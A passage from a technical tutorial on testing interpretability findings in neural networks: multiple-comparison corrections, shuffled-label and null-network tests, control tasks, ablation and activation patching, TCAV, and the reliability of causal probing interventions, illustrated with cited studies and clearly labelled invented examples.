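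The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests. Here, 0.05 / 36,864 is about 1.4 in a million, which corresponds to 4.69 standard deviations and an AUROC of about 0.77. The chance that any unrelated neuron exceeds this threshold is at most 5%. This holds even if the neurons are correlated, although the threshold is then stricter than necessary. More examples lower the AUROC threshold, to about 0.62 with 250 positives and 250 negatives.

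The correction can make a seemingly strong result non-significant. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) searched 2,304 neurons of TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, for neurons that track diagnosis codes in emergency-department records. It picked the best pair of neuron and code for each of four prediction tasks. After a Bonferroni correction for all the pairs, two of the four had small p-values (0.000002 and 0.006), while the others had p-values of 0.89 and 1.00.

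One of the neurons that failed the test ranked first among all 2,304 for its code, transport accidents. Ranking first is not evidence in itself, because some neuron always ranks first. To pass, a neuron had to respond much more to one code than to the others. Knauer and Rodner also note that their test treats the neurons as independent, although neurons in the same network are not.

### Confirming, shuffling and counting false discoveries

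The confirmation set is the simplest protection against luck because it reduces the number of tests. If the user picks five neurons on the discovery set and tests only those on 50 new positives and 50 new negatives, the Bonferroni cutoff is 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, and the AUROC threshold falls from 0.77 to about 0.64.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) shows how much a score can shrink on new data. Robbani searched the 1,024 attention heads (parallel parts of the attention blocks) of Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model, for heads whose activations place demographic groups as far apart as the groups' survey answers do. For groups defined by age and political party, the best head had a correlation of 0.74 with the survey data. When Robbani chose heads on one part of the data and scored them on another, the correlation was 0.59 to 0.63.

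The next test uses shuffled labels to measure what luck can do on the user's own data:

1. Run the search and note the best neuron's score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples, leaving the activations as they are.
3. Score every neuron on the shuffled labels and write down only the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of shuffles whose highest score is at least the real one) / (K + 1)

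where K is the number of shuffles. If 12 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real score, p is 13 / 1,000 = 0.013. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which compares how different models represent the same inputs, uses a formula of the same form. Adding 1 to both numbers treats the real labels as one more possible shuffle and prevents a p-value of exactly zero.

The test has to take the maximum score over all neurons for each shuffle of the labels. If the user compared the best neuron only with its own scores on shuffled labels, the p-value wouldn't account for choosing that neuron from 36,864. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the activations, so the maximum also accounts for correlations between neurons. If the user tried several layers or pooling methods, the maximum for each shuffle has to cover all of them.

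In Robbani's study, the best of 1,024 heads often reached a correlation of 0.3 or more by chance. The 95th percentile of this chance maximum was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the demographic attributes. The real maximum exceeded that percentile for all six combinations of attributes, but only slightly for race and religion, where the best head reached 0.45 (p = 0.0155). That head's correlation fell to between 0.21 and 0.32 on held-out data.

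Shuffling the labels has to preserve the dataset's structure. With matched pairs, the user randomly swaps the labels within each pair. If all of a patient's notes share a label, they should still share one after shuffling. Otherwise the shuffled data would contain more independent examples than the real data, and the p-value would be too small.

The Bonferroni correction and the maximum both guard against even a single false neuron. That is sensible for a claim about one particular neuron, but a user who wants a list of candidates may accept a few mistakes. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false findings among all findings. The user sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which

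p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ 0.05 × i / m

and keeps the first i neurons. As an illustration, suppose this selects 40 of 36,864 neurons. The cutoff is then 0.05 × 40 / 36,864 = 0.000054. Luck alone would produce about 36,864 × 0.000054 = 2 neurons below that cutoff, or 5% of 40. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, the AUROC threshold would be 0.72 instead of 0.77.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, writes the same rule as an adjusted p-value:

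q₍ᵢ₎ = the smallest value of p₍ⱼ₎ × m / j for any j ≥ i

and accepts results below 0.05. The 5% is an average over many searches, so any one list may contain more false neurons or none. The standard guarantee also requires p-values that are independent or positively related.

Shuffling is a slow way to get p-values for this method. The smallest p-value that K shuffles can give is 1 / (K + 1), so accepting a single neuron out of 36,864 could take over 737,000 shuffles. It is easier to calculate the p-values from the bell-shaped distribution above, or to apply the method only to the few candidates that reach the confirmation set.

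### Resampling and new seeds

A finding that is unlikely to be due to chance can still depend on which examples the user collected. To check this with the bootstrap, the user draws a new dataset of the same size from the discovery examples, allowing repeats, and runs the search again. Each repetition reuses the recorded activations, so running a few hundred takes little compute. A neuron's place in the top ten is stable if it recurs in 190 of 200 repetitions, but not if it recurs in only 40.

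Robbani similarly chose the best head on random halves of the demographic groups. For religion and party, the same head was best in 87 of 200 halves, far more than chance would produce with 1,024 candidates. For race and religion, the choice of best head was close to random.

In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) measured how much a concept direction (CAV) changes when the user draws new random negatives. They used 10 to 300 negatives, computing 50 CAVs at each size, on models for images, text, tables and image-text combinations. The variance fell roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of negatives, so doubling the negatives roughly halved it. They also proved this for large N, under some technical conditions. Computing the CAV as a difference of means gave the most stable results for a given amount of computation.

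In most settings, the variance of TCAV scores stopped falling as the number of negatives (N) grew, even though the CAVs kept getting steadier. This is because some images have a class score that barely responds to the CAV, and a tiny change in the CAV's direction can switch that response from a rise to a fall. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend averaging the score over several runs with fewer negatives each, which reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs.

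Their analysis keeps the positive examples fixed, so it measures only part of the uncertainty. With 20 photographs of pigment networks and 10,000 random lesions, the CAV would be almost identical each time the user redrew the negatives, but 20 different photographs might produce a very different CAV. The bootstrap should therefore resample the positives too.

Random seeds matter only when something is trained. A neuron's AUROC is the same every time on the same data, but some probes start training from random weights or train on the examples in random order. The user can train such a probe with five or ten seeds and report the range. Any claim about a type of network, rather than one trained copy, requires retraining the network itself, which is a much harder test.

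### Control tasks and probe selectivity

A trained probe can also succeed by memorising words, as Antverg and Belinkov found for parts of speech. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control task to measure this. Each distinct word is given a random part of speech that stays the same in every sentence, so a probe can predict these labels on new sentences only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

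They measured probe selectivity, the gap in accuracy between the real and the random labels, on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 parts of speech:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Probe selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
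| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the large one could have got much of its accuracy by memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). This may be because individual words are easier to identify in the first layer.

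The method suits properties of words. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that it is less clear how to apply it to whole sentences, which seldom occur twice. One option is to shuffle the labels between entire sequences, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) did for models trained on artificial tasks, using ten shuffles and three separately trained copies of each model. On a task with two possible answers, the control probes stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%.

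For negated findings, the wording of the dataset can partly control for memorisation. If each finding, such as "pneumonia", appears equally often in negated and affirmed form, memorising the words can't help a probe that reads the activations at the finding.

The main objection to control tasks is that they test the classifier and not the concept. Suppose 95% of the photographs with a pigment network contain a ruler, and only 5% of the others do. A probe that detects rulers is 95% accurate on the real labels and about 50% accurate on random ones, so its selectivity is 45 points, although it doesn't detect pigment networks. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a network genuinely encodes the property, but this claim is too strong, because a probe that detects only rulers can also have high selectivity.

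*Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to check whether a model saw a benchmark during training, therefore requires a second control besides the random labels. This control is the strongest classifier that can be trained on surface differences between the two sets of examples. For clinical notes, the bag-of-words classifier from the earlier section on negatives could serve as this control.

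A control task's score depends partly on the classifier and partly on how clearly the network represents individual words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe's accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the language model's weights were random. Bau Lab uses the term "selectivity test" differently, to mean applying a finished probe to another concept, where it should do no better than chance. For example, a past-tense probe shouldn't be able to pick out negative sentences.

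A search for single neurons doesn't need a separate control task, because it has no weights to train. Shuffling the labels and taking the maximum score across neurons already measures how well the search can fit arbitrary labels.

### Null networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond because the standard analysis tested a great many of them without correcting for the number of tests.

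The paper produces a similar result with a copy of BERT with entirely random weights. It ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and looked for components of the activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05. A correction for multiple tests should remove them, but it is harder to dismiss the fact that a linear probe on the same random network also did better than guessing.

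The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with null networks. The researchers run the same analysis on B randomized copies and calculate

p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

This is the formula for shuffled labels, with random networks in place of shuffles. The p-value can be as low as 1/21, or about 0.048, with only 20 random networks, and about 0.01 with 100.

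The first experiment averaged the activations over each of 1,000 sentences and trained a linear probe for sentiment on every layer of BERT and of 100 randomized copies. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies, although the later layers showed a growing advantage. In the second experiment, the probes predicted each word's part of speech in 500 sentences, and only those on the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

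The other layers may still contain this information. Even in a random network, each word starts with its own list of numbers, and much of that survives the random layers, so a probe can learn that "awful" is common in bad reviews. If a layer fails the test, the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that training added anything to that layer. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest difference. Passing the test is limited evidence too, since a trained network could be better than a random one at representing rulers.

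A third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. Its 100 null networks kept the trained word vectors and had random weights only in the later blocks. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random blocks reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained blocks improved it slightly. The final layers passed the test, although most of the location information available to the probe was already in the word vectors.

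The choice of null depends on the claim:

| Null | What a better score in the trained network supports |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Training made the concept easier to read |
| Trained word vectors, random blocks | The blocks add something to the word vectors |
| A random rotation of the layer's activations | Single neurons match the concept better than arbitrary directions do |
| An earlier checkpoint from training | The concept became easier to read later in training |

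To test a neuron, the user repeats the entire search in each null network and records the score of that network's best neuron. The rotation is the most relevant null for claims about individual neurons, and *Network Dissection* used it for that purpose. It also takes little compute, because it needs only the recorded activations.

### Confirmation on newly gathered images

In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) tested neuron labels on images collected after choosing the labels. They trained ResNet50V2, an image classifier, to recognise ten types of scene, and studied the 64 neurons in a late layer. For each neuron, they compared the images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum with those that activated it to at most 20%. A logic program then searched about two million Wikipedia categories for one that fitted the first group but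 not the second, a step called concept induction.

The researchers next searched Google Images for each label. They used 80% of the results to check whether each neuron was active (above zero) on at least 80% of the images for its label. Neuron 1, labeled "cross walk," was active on 165 of 186 such images (89%) and on 29% of the images for other labels.

Twenty neurons passed this check. Dalal and colleagues ran the final test on the remaining 20% of the images, using the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of two groups of activations. Dividing its statistic U by the number of positive-negative pairs gives the AUROC. The p-value was below 0.05 for 19 of the 20 neurons. By chance alone, about one test in 20 would fall below that cutoff. Most of the p-values were below 0.00001, so correcting for multiple tests would change little.

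The 80% rule ignores false alarms, so the final test is important. *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, by Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler, reports a replication in which a neuron labeled "counter and bulletin board" was active on 97.5% of the images for its label and 96.9% of all the others. The neuron passed the 80% rule but failed the Mann–Whitney test (p = 0.68).

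When they retrained the network on the original ten scenes, 15 of 19 candidates had p-values below 0.05. All 15 would remain significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg method, but only 10 would under a Bonferroni correction. With other sets of scenes, the test confirmed 17 of 23, 19 of 19 and 7 of 8 candidates. Retraining also changed the labels. Neuron 22 was a "skyscraper" neuron in the original network and a "bus" neuron in the new one. This is expected if the layer starts from random weights, because a neuron's number then has no fixed link to a concept.

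*Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data* (Das, Dalal and Hitzler, 2025) applied the method to an older type of network that sorts news stories into four topics. GPT-4 wrote the test sentences, and each test used 10 with the concept and 10 without. Of 53 neurons, 31 passed the first check and 25 passed the second, and 23 of those had p-values below 0.05.

For 20 neurons, the test statistic had the most extreme value possible with 10 sentences in each group, which requires every sentence with the concept to activate the neuron more than every sentence without it. Chance alone would produce an average of only 53 / 184,756 ≈ 0.0003 such neurons. But the same table lists one of the 20 as active on 80% of the sentences with its concept and 10% of those without. Both results can't be right if they use the same sentences and threshold, so the p-values need rechecking. Many neurons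 also share a label, such as "Iraq, Gaza Strip, Baghdad," and may respond to world news in general.

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, looked more closely at false alarms in the original network. They measured how often each neuron responded to images without its concept, at several thresholds relative to its maximum activation:

| Label and neuron | Hit rate above 0 | False alarms above 0 | Above 20% of maximum | Above 40% | Above 60% |
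|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building (0) | 89% | 72% | 40% | 12% | 2.3% |
| Central reservation (43) | 96% | 85% | 58% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Buffet (62) | 84% | 33% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Skyscraper (54) | 99% | 70% | 27% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| Skyscraper (22, 26, 54 and 63 together) | 81% | 13% | 0.9% | 0.02% | 0% |

A higher threshold removes most false alarms but also misses more images that contain the concept. Even at the lowest threshold, requiring four "skyscraper" neurons to be active together reduced false alarms from 70% to 13%, but it also lowered the hit rate by about 18 percentage points.

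For "buffet" at the 20% threshold, about 12% of images without a buffet activate the neuron. The paper calls such rates error margins and mistakenly concludes that a detection has at most about a 12% chance of being wrong. If 1% of images contained a buffet, at least 93% of the activations would be false alarms.

The researchers then checked the rates on 1,050 scene photographs to which crowd workers had added missing labels. Some rates were lower than on the Google images, but at the 20% threshold the rate rose from 12% to 26% for "buffet" and from 7% to 16% for "cross walk". The paper also reports a p-value of 0.0000006 for an overall decrease. That test included only concepts that had already shown a significant decrease on the same photographs, so a tiny p-value was almost inevitable.

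## Testing whether the model uses the neurons

A neuron can respond to a concept, pass every test against chance and still have no effect on the model's answers. A neuron in an MLP block affects the rest of a transformer only through its output weights. If its activation is a and its column of the matrix W₂ is w, it adds a · w to the residual stream. When w is close to zero, the neuron has almost no influence, even if it responds perfectly to negated findings. Another neuron can also cancel its contribution, or later layers can be insensitive to it.

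The next layer may undo part of what a layer adds to the residual stream. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured these additions for about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven families of open-weight models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers tended to make opposing contributions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2.

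To find out whether a neuron matters, the user changes its activation and watches the output. Changing it from a to a′ changes the output of the MLP block by exactly

(a′ − a) · w

### Five ways to change an activation

The methods differ in their choice of a′, and each relies on an assumption:

| Method | New activation a′ | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Zero is a neutral value for this neuron |
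| Mean ablation | The neuron's average over ordinary inputs | The average is a neutral value |
| Resample ablation | Its value on another input, chosen at random | The other input has nothing relevant in common with this one |
| Activation patching | Its value on the other member of a matched pair | The pair differs only in the concept |
| Forcing on | A fixed high value | The neuron reaches this value in normal use |

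Zero is an ordinary value for a neuron that is inactive on most inputs. But if a neuron's activations have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, zero is 8 standard deviations below the mean. Setting that neuron to zero gives the later layers a value that never occurred in training. The model may then give a wrong answer because those layers can't handle the unusual value, regardless of what the neuron normally does.

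Mean ablation reduces this problem but doesn't always solve it. A neuron that is 0 on half of all inputs and 4 on the other half has a mean of 2, a value it never takes. Resample ablation uses only real values, but the result depends on which input they come from. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took replacement values from 15 other prompts and found large differences between them, so the user should average over many prompts. When changing several neurons at once, it is safer to take all their values from the same input, because values from different inputs may form a combination that never occurs.

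Patching makes a more specific prediction than ablation does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with two landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in," but replace the activation with the stored one.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome."

Damage alone could make the model fail to answer "Rome," but it would seldom produce "Paris."

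Forcing a neuron on, as Suau and colleagues did with GPT-2's "expert units," tests only whether it can produce an effect.

### A fair test for negated findings

The test needs a behaviour that depends on the concept, such as answering "Does the patient have pneumonia?" about a short note. The user could compare the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" on a pair of notes such as "The scan shows no pneumonia" and "The scan shows new pneumonia." If "no" and "new" are one token each, "pneumonia" has the same position in both notes, and the user can copy activations from one to the other at that token. The pairs should come from the confirmation set, excluding any that the model gets wrong without an intervention, because those have no correct behaviour to disrupt.

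Language models give every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. A convenient measure is the difference

D = logit of "Yes" − logit of "No"

The user patches the neurons from the affirmed note into the negated one and calculates how much of the gap between the notes this closes:

R = (D patched − D negated) / (D affirmed − D negated)

For example, if D is −3 for the negated note, 3 for the affirmed note and −1.5 after patching, R is 1.5 / 6 = 0.25.

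The result needs to be compared with the result for random neurons from the same layer whose activations have a similar average and spread, because neurons with large activations can disturb the output more, whatever they respond to. But most random neurons have nearly the same activation on both notes, so copying their values changes almost nothing. A stricter control changes the random neurons' activations enough to alter the residual stream by the same amount as the chosen neurons do.

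The user also has to measure side effects. The model should still answer questions about the patient's age or a second finding in the note, and it should predict ordinary text as well as before. Questions about "The patient did not attend" show whether the neurons handle negation in general. These are invented results for four candidate neurons:

| Neurons changed | R for the pneumonia question | Additional errors on unrelated questions |
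|---|---|---|
| Four candidates | 0.40 | 1% |
| Four matched random neurons, average of 99 sets | 0.01 | 1% |
| Four matched random neurons, highest of 99 sets | 0.06 | 4% |

No random set matches the candidates, so the p-value is 1 / (99 + 1) = 0.01. This would be good evidence that the model uses the candidates, although they close less than half the gap.

A fall in the model's confidence would be much weaker evidence, because almost any damage can cause one. In this invented example, the probability of the correct answer, "No," falls equally far for two different reasons:

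| Situation | "No" | "Yes" | All other words | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −2.4 |
| The model loses the negation | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | −0.5 |
| The ablation does general damage | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | −2.5 |

D rises only when the model's output shifts towards "Yes." In the last row, the model has become less likely to give any sensible answer, but "No" is still more likely than "Yes" by about as much as before.

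In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran an early test with controls of this kind. They studied the older model GPT-2 XL, for which GPT-4 had written descriptions of about 300,000 neurons. They first checked 300 of the descriptions that GPT-4 itself had scored highest. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the examples that fitted its description, and only 50% of the examples that activated it fitted the description.

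They then patched neurons in tasks that depended on a concept, such as converting miles to kilometres, changing a verb's tense or naming a country's capital. Patching neurons that GPT-4 had linked to the concept usually changed the answers about as often as patching random neurons. Patching neurons chosen because they were more active on the concept than on other words changed the answers much more often. That selection method is close to a custom concept probe, so the result is encouraging for probes.

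But it took a lot of neurons. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this method accounted for 80% of the effect, and 20% of a layer in GPT-2 XL is over 1,200 neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted. A far smaller set was later enough for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, but it still contained roughly 200 neurons.

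### TCAV and sensitivity to a direction

Researchers who work with image models often test a CAV instead of single neurons. The TCAV scores mentioned earlier come from a method that *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* calls testing with CAVs. It calculates how quickly the score for a class would change if the activations moved along the CAV:

S(x) = limit of [h(z + εv) − h(z)] / ε as ε approaches 0 = ∇h(z) · v

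Here z is the layer's activations for photograph x, h is the score for a class such as melanoma, and v is the CAV, scaled to length 1. The gradient ∇h(z) lists how quickly the score rises with each activation. S is a directional derivative, and the TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which S is positive.

The following table gives invented gradients for four melanoma photographs in a layer with two neurons. The pigment-network CAV is (0.6, 0.8), and the random direction is (0.8, −0.6).

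| Photograph | Gradient | S along the CAV | S along the random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 | 0.4 |

For the first photograph, S along the CAV is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. S is positive for three of the four photographs, so the TCAV score is 0.75. But the random direction also scores 0.75, even though it is at right angles to the CAV, so a high score means little without a significance test.

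The original test trains the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random negatives each time. A t-test then checks whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, with a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses. This sounds strict, but with so many runs even a tiny difference becomes significant. If the scores have an average of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the t-statistic is

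0.03 / (0.1 / √500) ≈ 6.7

which is far beyond the usual cutoff of about 2. All the runs share the same positive examples, so they also aren't 500 independent pieces of evidence about the concept. Nor is 0.5 always the right comparison. If the layers after z were linear, the gradient would be the same for every photograph, and almost any direction, including a random one, would score either 0 or 1.

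In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) applied the test to pairs they expected to be unrelated: colour for the class "apron" and texture for the class "great white shark." The t-test gave a significant result every time. They replaced it with a shuffled-label test, which compares the real CAV's score with the scores of CAVs trained on shuffled labels, and replaced the gradient with a larger step along the CAV. With both changes, the false positive rate fell to 5% for aprons and 13% for sharks, and to zero after a correction for multiple tests. The shuffled-label test alone, with the original gradient, still gave 60% false positives for sharks. Some of the shark positives may be real, since nobody knows for certain that the network ignores a shark's texture.

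TCAV did better in an experiment where its inventors could check its scores. They added captions to pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each one relied on the pictures, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results.

A gradient and an ablation can disagree because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change from the neuron's current activation, while ablation measures the effect of replacing that activation. Suppose the melanoma score rises one-for-one with a neuron's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays level. At an activation of 3, the gradient is zero, but setting the neuron to zero lowers the score by 1. At an activation of 0, the gradient is 1, but zero ablation changes nothing.

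Pfau and colleagues' larger step is a compromise between the two:

score at (z + αv) − score at z

They tested it on images of lymph nodes, after increasing the contrast of cancerous tissue in the training images so that the network would learn to rely on contrast. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded the real effect. The larger step correctly identified which of two images was more sensitive to contrast 92% of the time, compared with 45% for the TCAV gradient (guessing would give 50%). In three other layers, the larger step was right for 83% to 91% of pairs and the gradient for 68% to 70%. TCAV was designed for whole classes, so ranking individual images is a harder test than it was meant to pass.

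### Why ablation can miss a neuron that matters

A network may have several ways to produce the same answer. An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1, two neurons A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

| Intervention | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
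| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating A or B alone has no effect, so someone who ablates one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters. Searching for the smallest set of neurons that preserves the behaviour gives two equally good answers, A alone and B alone. Philosophers call it overdetermination when each of two causes is enough by itself. Setting either neuron to 1 when X is 0 shows that it can affect the output.

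If X = 1 stands for a negated finding, patching A from a negated note into an affirmed one changes the answer, but patching it from the affirmed note into the negated one doesn't. The reverse would be true in a network that requires both neurons to be active, so the user should patch every pair in both directions. This may not be enough in a large network, where the alternative pathways can depend on the context and nobody knows in advance which intervention will separate them.

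In the example, B does the same thing whether or not A is working. In a language model, an ablation can also change what the remaining components do, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. They studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. In one case, when they replaced the output of the attention block in layer 18, the attention block in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some later MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the most likely answer, lowered it by less.

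With invented contributions to the logit of the correct answer, the two reactions add up like this:

| Source of the contribution | Normal run | After ablating layer 18's attention |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in layer 18 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Attention in layer 20 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Later MLP blocks | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Layer 18 contributes 3 to the answer's total, but ablating it lowers that total by only 0.5. McGrath and colleagues had expected ablating a layer to lower the total by at least the layer's direct contribution, since it might also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller. The developers had trained this model without dropout, a method that switches off parts of the network at random and so encourages backups, so dropout can't explain the result. These experiments ablated whole blocks, and ablating single neurons may trigger less compensation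 or none.

The corrections that Patrawala and colleagues found could have a similar effect. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. If a layer adds 5 units along some direction and the next layer normally removes 2 of them, ablating the first layer would also eliminate the correction, for a net loss of 3. The corrections were most frequent at tokens such as numbers, dates and line breaks. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break averaged 12.4 corrections across the layers, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability."

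To look for such compensation, the user can record the later layers during the ablation and compare them with a normal run. Holding those layers at their normal values prevents compensation, which isolates the neuron's direct effect. Ablating all the neurons with similar responses together also helps. If the answer still doesn't change, the model doesn't need those neurons to produce it on these inputs, but it may still use them when they aren't ablated.

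### Why patching can succeed for the wrong reason

Patching a direction can produce the opposite error. Let a be the activations on the source input and b those on the input that the user wants to change. Patching along a direction v of length 1 gives

b + (a · v − b · v) v

Makelov and colleagues showed that this can change the output even if the model doesn't use v. In a simplified version of their example, the first coordinate differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output. They call such a direction disconnected. The second coordinate would affect the output if it changed, but it is zero for both inputs, which makes it dormant. The source is (1, 0) and the other input is (−1, 0):

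| What the user patches | Activations afterwards | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | None |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | None |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | None |
| The diagonal direction (1, 1) / √2 | (0, 1) | Yes |

The diagonal patch uses the difference in the first coordinate to raise the second, so it activates a pathway that is normally inactive for both inputs. The output then changes just as it would if the model stored the concept along the diagonal.

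This can happen in MLP blocks because many directions in the space of neuron activations don't affect the block's output. If a block has four times as many neurons as output dimensions, at least three quarters of the dimensions of that space have no effect. Makelov and colleagues found an example in a task where a language model has to work out which of two people receives something. A direction in one MLP layer seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier research had found that this layer contributed very little. They also found a direction in the residual stream that encoded the same information and held up under further tests, so the method can give correct results.

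The user can check a direction by patching the whole MLP layer. If that has no effect but patching the direction does, the direction's effect probably comes from a dormant pathway or from disrupting two signals about the names that normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider the second explanation unlikely, because the cancellation would have to happen in a great many layers. Patching a single neuron can mislead in the same way. If two neurons always have the same activation and opposite output weights, they have no joint effect, but patching only one of them will change the output.

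### How precisely interventions change a concept

An intervention on a concept should change that concept completely and leave everything else unchanged. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) measured both properties in BERT. The researchers used sentences such as "The boy with the keys locks the door," with the verb hidden for the model to predict. They tried to change whether the model represented the subject, "boy," as singular or plural without affecting its representation of "keys."

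Separate linear and nonlinear probes, which they trained on other sentences, judged the result. Completeness is

C = 1 − d(probabilities after the intervention, intended probabilities)

where d is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the aim is "plural" and the probe gives it a probability of 90%, C is 0.9. Canby and colleagues call the second property selectivity, but "intervention selectivity" avoids confusion with the selectivity of neurons and probes. It is

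S = 1 − (change in the probabilities for "keys") / (largest possible change)

Reliability combines the two as 2CS / (C + S), which is low if either one is low. These are some of the results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength:

| Intervention | Completeness | Intervention selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch singular and plural using linear probes (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
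| Switch them using a nonlinear probe (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Remove the information about number (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

Making an intervention stronger eventually made it less selective. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that when a powerful intervention changes the model's behaviour, it is hard to tell whether the change to the concept or the side effects caused it. Nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, while the linear switch was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

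Removing the concept was much less reliable than switching it. Canby and colleagues suggest this is because no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so the altered activations don't correspond to any possible input. The same argument favours patching over zero ablation for negated findings, since a note can affirm pneumonia instead of ruling it out. But the probes used to measure the results weren't trained on activations with the concept removed, so probe error may explain part of the low completeness.

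*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) extends these measurements to larger models and tests a method that needs no probe to change the activations. The method moves them in whichever direction most increases the logit of the desired word relative to the original one, such as "are" relative to "is." On natural sentences in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its reliability was 0.87, compared with 0.77 for AlterRep. The gap was larger in the small model Pythia-70M, where the method scored 0.89 and AlterRep scored 0.49.

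The method is useful for controlling a model, but it is a poor test of whether the model uses a concept, because it is designed to change the output. In the last layer, the direction depends only on the output weights of the two words, so it could push "Yes" above "No" in the pneumonia test even if the model had ignored the note.

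## Custom probes in medicine, chess and psychology

Specialist concepts are usually harder to probe for than everyday ones because labelling takes experts' time, the experts often disagree, and the network may never have learned the concept. Each of the four studies below used a different source of labels: example photographs, a second AI model, a chess program and a personality questionnaire.

### Diabetic retinopathy

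Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it from 0 (none) to 4 (most advanced) by looking for signs such as microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the paper that introduced TCAV, tested whether a network that grades the disease relied on the same signs. The network was apparently the one that Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained on more than 1.6 million photographs for *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*.

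The concepts came from medical practice and included scars from laser treatment. The TCAV paper doesn't report how many photographs were used for each concept or who labelled them. It compares the concepts with one another, so the negatives for each concept were probably photographs of the others. One doctor then compared the results with normal diagnostic practice.

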